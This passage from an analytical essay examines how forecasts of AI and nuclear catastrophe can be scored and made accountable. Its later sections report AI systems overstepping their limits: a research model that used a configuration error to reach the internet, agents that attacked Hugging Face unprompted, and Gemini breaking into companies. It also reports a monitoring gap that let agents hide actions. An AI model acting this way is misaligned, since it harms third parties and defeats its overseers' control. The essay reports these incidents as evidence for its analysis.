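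The obvious danger is that forecasters will agree on an easy answer. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that only the last remains stable if everyone knows that one of the three always does the work and believes that careful research leads to the same answer. The others then have to do the research to match her.

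Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this in terms of a "Schelling point", an answer people settle on without talking. If forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the Schelling point is the most accurate answer. But the volunteers who divided $100 for Schelling settled on an even split because it stood out. There was no true answer for them to find, so their success doesn't show whether people who need to coordinate will look for one.

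Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon resolve. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They offered one group prizes for the best Brier scores and another group prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

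| Group | Median error, relative to the control group's average (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

The unit is the standard deviation of errors in the control group. The two groups with an incentive were almost equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which also included people's estimates of the best and worst cases, those rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than those rewarded for matching.

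This is good evidence that trying to match experts' forecasts can make people work as hard as trying to be right. But the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for the best Brier scores, so the forecasts people were trying to match were tied to real events. With extinction, the panel's own forecasts couldn't be scored against an outcome either.

The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under thirteen policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Some of their judgments agree with later research, such as the small benefit they expected from banning gatherings of more than fifty people. But they ranked a strict three-week stay-at-home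 order as the best single policy, and later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that most real orders were looser than the one in the question.

The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. So the teams could agree closely on the policies while sharing a large error about the epidemic.

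Karger and colleagues' mathematical model of reciprocal scoring assumes there are no such errors. In the model, forecasters' estimates are scattered around the truth, and more research effort reduces the scatter, so a bigger prize leads to better forecasts. If the estimates are instead scattered around a number ten times too high, a bigger prize brings them closer together around that wrong number, and the forecasters' scores improve.

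A forecaster who thinks the others are biased has a reason to hide her opinion. If she thinks extinction has a 20% chance but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%, she earns more by writing 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect bias from one another. That is plausible for forecasts of oil prices, but the XPT brought together people who thought each other badly wrong about AI. Even in the COVID study, seven of the nineteen forecasters who answered an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15%.

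Narayanan and Kapoor add that the XPT has now published its medians, so a future contestant who wants to guess what others will say can start from those numbers and adjust them slightly. The range of estimates would narrow from one tournament to the next without anybody learning anything about AI. titotal describes how estimates can also converge without prizes. A well-known thinker gives a new danger a 5% probability, others stay near that number out of deference, and soon 5% is the moderate position. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

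Reciprocal scoring is more useful for comparing policies, because it forces organisers to word the question carefully. People who forecast deaths with and without a mask mandate may predict more deaths with the mandate, even if they think masks save lives, because they assume that governments impose mandates when an epidemic is severe. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the government introduces the policy immediately and that nothing else changes. Anyone who compares the chance of an AI catastrophe with and without a new law needs the same precaution, since a legislature might pass the law only after a serious scare.

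### Near-term signs

In 2022, Karger and colleagues suggested having forecasters predict each other's judgments to assess explanations and questions as well as probabilities. Forecasters could predict which explanations others would find insightful, or which short-range questions others would find most revealing about a long-range danger. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a more direct way to find such questions.

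The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events would change that probability. A conditional tree is a diagram of the answers. Each branch shows an event happening or not happening, and each path ends with the probability of extinction if events turn out that way. The interviews produced 75 questions precise enough for their answers to be checked later.

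A question's value is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer can be expected to remove. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 0.25%, the average among the superforecasters in the study, and thinks a warning sign has a 3% chance of appearing. If the sign appears, her estimate will rise tenfold, to 2.5%. If it doesn't, her estimate will fall to about 0.18%. On the standard mathematical measure of uncertainty, learning whether the sign appears can be expected to remove about 7% of her uncertainty.

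The best question in the study did about as well. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, and it removed an average of 6.3% of the uncertainty of the eight superforecasters who rated it. The best question that resolves by 2030 removed 3.6%. It asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping 5% of its adults from voting in a national election. The best of the popular questions on forecasting websites removed 0.3%.

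The numbers come from very few people. The question about shutting people out scored high partly because one respondent had a strong opinion, and every question had at least one respondent who expected to learn little or nothing from it. The superforecasters would raise their probability of extinction about thirteenfold if that sign appeared, while experts who were already worried would not quite double theirs.

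Such questions shorten the wait and can show who is better at predicting the signs, but not who is right about how much the signs change the risk. Suppose someone says that a sign has a 3% chance of appearing by 2030 and would raise the risk of extinction tenfold. The 3% can be tested in 2030, but the tenfold increase can't be tested until 2100, and then only if people are still alive to test it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters revise their estimates as they had said they would. This would expose forecasters who keep finding reasons not to revise, but someone can revise as promised and still have chosen the wrong size of revision.

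The signs are also unlikely, so their absence is weak evidence, though stronger than survival. In the invented example, the forecaster will most probably wait years and then move only from 0.25% to 0.18%. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the best questions to the public, along with a question about extinction and pairs of questions linking each sign to extinction. The series closes on 1 July 2100.

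### Near misses and fault trees

Hellman wants to estimate the risk of nuclear war the way engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident, and he uses the Concorde as an example. Before July 2000 the supersonic airliner had never had a fatal crash, so on that measure it was the safest plane in the world. That month one crashed after a tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank and the fuel caught fire. Concorde tyres had already been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of ordinary airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a tank. An analyst who multiplied the frequencies of the separate steps could have seen the danger in advance. A diagram of all the paths to an accident is called an event tree, or a fault tree if the analyst works backwards from the accident.

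This replaces an unscorable question with several that can be scored. Forecasters could predict how often tyres would burst and check their predictions within a year. Hellman thinks the history of nuclear crises offers similar evidence. He compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss. Every toss so far has come up tails, but sometimes the coin has teetered on its edge first.

He estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, which matches the rate implied by RAND's panel in 1964. He reaches this figure by ruling out higher and lower ones. At 10% a year, the chance of getting through the sixty-six years from 1955 without such a war would have been about one in a thousand. Survival is therefore strong evidence against a rate that high, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. The chances of sixty-six years without such a war are 52% and 94% at those rates, which favours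 the lower figure by only 1.8 to 1.

Hellman therefore needs a different argument against 0.1%. One crisis as bad as Cuba in sixty-six years suggests about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks it likely that at least one of the fifteen would end in war. This holds only if each crisis has at least a 4.5% chance of ending in war. The participants in the Cuban crisis disagreed about that chance. Douglas Dillon, one of Kennedy's advisers, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought he might not live out the week. Kennedy's lower figure of one in three would make war almost certain over fifteen crises, whereas his adviser McGeorge Bundy's estimate of one in 100 would make the chance 14%.

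The rate of crises is uncertain too. One crisis in sixty-six years is statistically compatible with a rate as high as one every twelve years or as low as one in more than two thousand years.

Some of the evidence about the Cuban missile crisis came out only decades later. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, its captain ordered the crew to arm the torpedo, and another officer talked him down. Hellman considers a roughly 25% chance that the torpedo would be used reasonable, since one of the two officers wanted to use it. But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the captain lost his temper, calmed down and never came close to firing. The same incident could therefore go into a fault tree as a 25% chance of nuclear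 war or as almost none.

Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to become a nuclear war (counting the Second World War, which did) and sorted the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios. They declined to give a probability because they thought any number would require considerable guesswork and probably be quite mistaken, given that historians disagree about how close each incident came. Some historians argue that many incidents came very near to nuclear war, and others that none has since 1945.

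War games might supply data for the last step, from crisis to nuclear war, and Hellman would like the American government to release more of them. He mentions one, described by the head of US Strategic Command in 2018, that ended in global nuclear war. In Schelling's games during the Berlin crisis, by contrast, the players kept calming things down. An analyst who relied on games would have to decide which of them resembled a real crisis.

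A tree can still be useful without a probability for its last step. Keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch at short notice may better deter a deliberate attack, but it also makes an accidental one more likely. Baum and colleagues point out that the right level of alert depends more on how these two risks compare than on the overall probability of war. Hellman suggests that analysts could also focus on how often major crises occur and how to prevent them. Major crises have happened before, so forecasts of future ones can be scored.

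### Markets in extinction

Prediction markets produce prices before the outcome is known, but those prices are a poor guide to how likely traders think extinction is. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity is extinct by the end of 2100. A buyer gets nothing if humanity survives and cannot collect if it doesn't, so the contract is worthless even to someone who thinks extinction has a 50% chance. Someone who sells it for three cents keeps the money if humanity survives and never has to pay out. The price should therefore fall towards zero whatever traders believe, just as the Brier score rewards a forecaster for saying 0%.

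A contract that pays $1 at the end of 2100 if humanity survives has the opposite payoff, and its holder could at least collect. But at 5% interest, that dollar is worth about 2.7 cents in late 2026. A trader who discounts at 5% and allows for the chance of extinction would pay 2.69 cents if she believes the superforecasters' 0.38% and 2.62 cents if she believes the experts' 3%. The two prices differ by less than a tenth of a cent. A rise in interest rates from 5% to 5.1% would lower the price by more than twice that difference.

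She may not make even that allowance, because an ordinary bond due in 2100 also pays only if someone is left to pay. The contract should therefore cost the same as the bond, and its price would reflect interest rates.

Disasters with survivors are somewhat better suited to markets. The winner of a bet on nuclear war might live to claim the money, but the betting exchange would also have to survive and the dollar would have to keep its value. Traders who doubt either will pay less for the contract, so its price will understate the risk.

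A private loan solves the problem that the worried side of a bet on extinction can never collect. The sceptic pays now, and the worried borrower repays with extra interest only if humanity survives. Suppose she would normally be willing to repay $163 in ten years for $100 today, which is 5% a year. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction before then, she should be willing to promise up to $204. A bank loan on ordinary terms would suit her even better, since she wouldn't have to repay that after an extinction either. A bet like this would have avoided Yudkowsky's problem, which was that he could win only when the world was about to end.

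The loan works best when the feared date is close and the borrower thinks the catastrophe is likely. At 5% interest, the $100 would grow to about $3,700 by the end of 2100, and a borrower who put the risk at 3% would promise only about $3,810. The lender would have to worry much more about whether the borrower's heirs would pay. If humanity survives, the heirs will owe the same sum whether the risk was 3% or 0.38%.

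## Does a published number make anyone answerable?

Someone is answerable when other people can demand an explanation from them and penalize them for a poor one, perhaps by firing them or ignoring their advice. Few people who publish a probability of catastrophe back it with a loan or a bet. Most risk only a bad score, which does them no harm unless somebody acts on it. A volunteer on Metaculus may have hundreds of scores without being answerable to anyone. Nobody scored Kennedy's odds of war over Cuba, but voters could have removed him from office for mishandling the crisis.

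Green implied that strategists could influence policy without facing consequences for their mistakes. If published probabilities answer that complaint, we should be able to say who can hold a forecaster accountable, for which claims, and what the forecaster could lose.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people definite hypotheses to examine. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Like the imagined Soviet first strike, the scenario was a chain of hypothetical events, but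 it included dates and quantities.

In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. For each quantity it compared the actual rate of progress with the rate in the scenario, so that 100% meant on schedule and 50% meant half as fast. These are some of the results in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
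| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories such as revenue and compute. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions would have made the forecast look better, at 75%, but seven of them were about compute, and the group did not want one subject to count for so much.

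At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of that year become 51. This moves the scenario's final leap from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The group also admitted to an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. The length of programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time had grown at 1.04 times the pace the group's model predicted, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph. After the scenario appeared, METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. In light of the trial, AI Futures Project told readers that it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025.

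*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives readers far more than Wohlstetter gave his, but the forecasters were grading their own predictions. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on pace, and one reader pointed out that they had never said how often a "frequently updated" model must be updated. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The strategists' claims about deterrence had the same weakness.

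The group regraded the scenario in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. They said they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the miss on SWE-bench no longer counted. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in what they measured. They conceded that China had not pooled its AI projects as the scenario described. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, though they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure this. They may be right, but forecasters who grade themselves will more readily question a measure when it shows they were wrong.

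The August update also included a simple model that anyone can rerun, so a critic can see which number to dispute. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that companies could do without human programmers once the speed-up reaches twentyfold. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Starting from a speed-up of 1.04, which he treats as a lower bound, would take 8.9 doublings and move the date to the spring of 2030.

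But the group also announced that its forecasts would from then on assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, while some of the authors had assumed none. The new rule is clearer, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because if a company slows down and the milestone arrives late, the authors can say their condition was not met. Within four months of the announcement, both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down.

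Other people have started grading forecasts too. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list on the forum LessWrong, grades forecasts by named people. It rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "mostly false". A two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* lists his prediction of AGI by 2027 as open and his predictions of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending. In both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay, the claims that matter most to a government are the last to resolve.

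People also disagree about how much a wrong forecast should change a forecaster's views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole overestimated that year's results but should not change their views much in response. If people expect human-level AI to come late because they think benchmarks reveal little about it, a benchmark result gives them no reason to reconsider.

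The group has gained the kind of influence that worried Green. In August 2026 its members proposed rules for American AI companies, and on 30 September, six weeks after the second grading, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, as AI Futures Project announced. Senators could check how his predictions had fared, which nobody could do for Nitze or Teller. But they weren't required to, and Kokotajlo risked only his reputation.

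### One number, several meanings

A senator who asked a witness only for a probability of doom would learn less than he might think. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put hers at about 15% and called herself an optimist. That is five times the median AI expert's figure in the XPT and about forty times the median superforecaster's, although "doom" may cover more than extinction. One sceptic in the follow-up project thought even 1% was high.

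In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, caused a stir by saying that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%, a lower number than Khan's, and that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market debut. Yet the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had already given 10 to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI turning out very badly at 25% the year before.

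People also wanted to know what the speaker intended to do, so the probabilities alone do not explain these reactions. A regulator who says 15% might mean that her agency has time to act, while an employee who says 10% about his own company's product leads people to ask why he still works there. Neither speaker commits to anything by giving a number. Khan would have been easier to hold to account if she had also named a probability at which she would want AI development to stop.

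### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the autumn of 2026, at considerable expense. If probabilities of catastrophe guide decisions, they should appear among the reasons the companies gave.

| Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
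| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic postpones training of its next model by at least six weeks, 30 November | It wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment first |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models, 30 November | Safety measures had to keep up with the pace of development |

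None of the four reasons is a probability of catastrophe. The first comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the second from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the fourth from Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the third, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei denied any incident had prompted the delay.

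Amodei (2026) had made the general case in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had convinced him to slow down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His warning has a deadline but no probability, and a year without such a takeover would not refute it, since he said only that a swarm could be capable of one.

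AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards, and these do not require a probability of catastrophe either. OpenAI has raised its rating for biological risk to "High", and Anthropic has moved to a stricter safety level, ASL-3. AI Futures Project counted both changes in its scenario's favour. Such ratings describe what a model could help someone do, without estimating how likely anyone is to do it.

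It makes sense to act on incidents and tests because outsiders can check whether a model reached the internet, whereas nobody can check a 25% chance of disaster. But the checking at OpenAI was incomplete. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but by late October, three weeks after training resumed, the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

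Probabilities may have influenced the decision even though the stated reasons did not include one. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed Amodei because he could imagine what a more capable swarm with the same faults would do. Someone who already gives disaster a 25% chance will take such a scenario more seriously than someone who gives it 0.1%. If his estimate did affect the decision, the public could not see how. No one could tell why the delay was six weeks rather than six months, because the company did not say how much it expected the risk to fall in that time.

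In November Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the common idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that the risk depends on what companies and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small. He is right that the risk is not fixed, but RAND's war panel took the same view and still gave two figures, one with better policies and one without. "Very small" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and Amodei's readers can't tell which, just as readers of the Joint Chiefs' assessment couldn't tell what a "fair" chance at the Bay of Pigs meant.

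In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz also doubts Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that rivals copy its safety practices, because it encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well. Amodei says that a company run this way can leave the world safer than it would be without the company. No outcome can show whether it did, just as peace could not show whether American missiles had prevented an attack.

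Amodei also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". A number would add more to this commitment than to any of the others. His 25% evidently did not meet the condition, because the company carried on. If he published the probability at which it would stop, and let outsiders see how the company arrived at its current estimate, employees and regulators could hold him to that commitment.

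For now, investors have more power over Amodei than forecasters do. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day, but this had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the time it announced the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. Caution did not lower the share price this time, but a share price reflects expected profits, so the rise is not a judgment on Amodei's estimate of the risk.

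### Probability and confidence

Officials could also ask analysts for more than a percentage. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser propose that analysts report their confidence in a probability separately from the probability itself. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how far new information could move the estimate.

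The last of these can change what a government should do. Suppose a precaution costs $4 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. If the risk is 3%, the precaution saves only $3 billion on average, so it is not worth buying. But suppose a year of research would show the risk to be either 0% or 6%, with equal chances, and the disaster could not happen during that year. The government could then wait and buy the precaution only if the risk turned out to be 6%, when it would save $6 billion on average, $2 billion more than it costs. Since there is a 50% chance of that result, the research is worth up to $1 billion. If research could not change the 3% estimate, it would be worth nothing, although the probability is the same.

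For extinction from AI, the XPT supplies most of what such a report would need. The evidence consists of theoretical arguments and disputed comparisons. Opinions vary widely. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, while the 75th percentile among superforecasters was only 1%. The follow-up project suggests that the questions resolving by 2030 will not bring the two sides much closer. A minister could then hear that the median expert says 3%, on weak evidence, that informed people's estimates range from almost zero to more than 12%, and that waiting a few years will probably not settle the disagreement. This is less convenient than a single figure, but it would stop her from treating the 3% like an insurer's estimate of car accidents.

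Reporting confidence could also let forecasters avoid blame, because someone who always adds "low confidence" has an excuse for every outcome. The claim about how much new information would change the estimate offers some protection, because others can check it long before 2100. A forecaster who says her estimate is unlikely to move, and then triples it within a year, has misjudged her own confidence. A LessWrong reader asked for this kind of information about *AI 2027*, including how volatile its estimates were and whether big swings would come with any warning. The forecasters' expected dates had moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier again by August 2026.

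### Who can inspect the reasons

Much of the reasoning about nuclear war was secret, including the 1982 briefing for Reagan and the CIA's estimates. Kahn did publish his figures, which allowed Green to attack them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that governments built nuclear weapons and kept tight control of them, while private companies lead the development of AI. People who forecast AI from outside government can therefore publish their models, spreadsheets and mistakes, and strangers can dispute them in the comments.

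Forecasts still depend on facts that companies keep to themselves. AI Futures Project could not be sure whether anyone had done a much larger training run in 2025 than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, because companies reveal so little about the computing power they use. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Participants in the Federation's roundtable suggested that the American government rely on existing corporate and tort law to influence AI companies. Making a company pay for the harm it causes is a heavier penalty than a bad Brier score. But courts generally act after the harm is done, so they could do nothing about human extinction.

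Publishing reasons is also of limited use if most of their readers think alike. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, describes a close community in which web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. The forecasters reply that anyone who suspects groupthink can inspect their reasons and look for the faulty step.

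Both points are fair. Openness helps a critic examine an argument, but it does not determine which questions people ask or whose criticism they notice. The praise for Kokotajlo's record shows this limit. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, his co-author on *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that "he got it all right", then listed several things he got wrong, such as the dates of American chip export controls and of AI's first victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy. The list lets readers discount the praise, but someone outside the community would have been a better judge.

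METR measures the task lengths that forecasters use to grade themselves, it has reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, and Amodei names it as an example of the outside evaluators that companies should admit. So far these ties have not kept it from publishing unwelcome results. Its trial undercut an estimate in *AI 2027*, and its review exposed flaws at OpenAI. METR can only report what it finds, but the legislation Amodei proposes would, as Mathur describes it, let regulators block the training or release of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. They would then have to explain how much risk they were prepared to accept.
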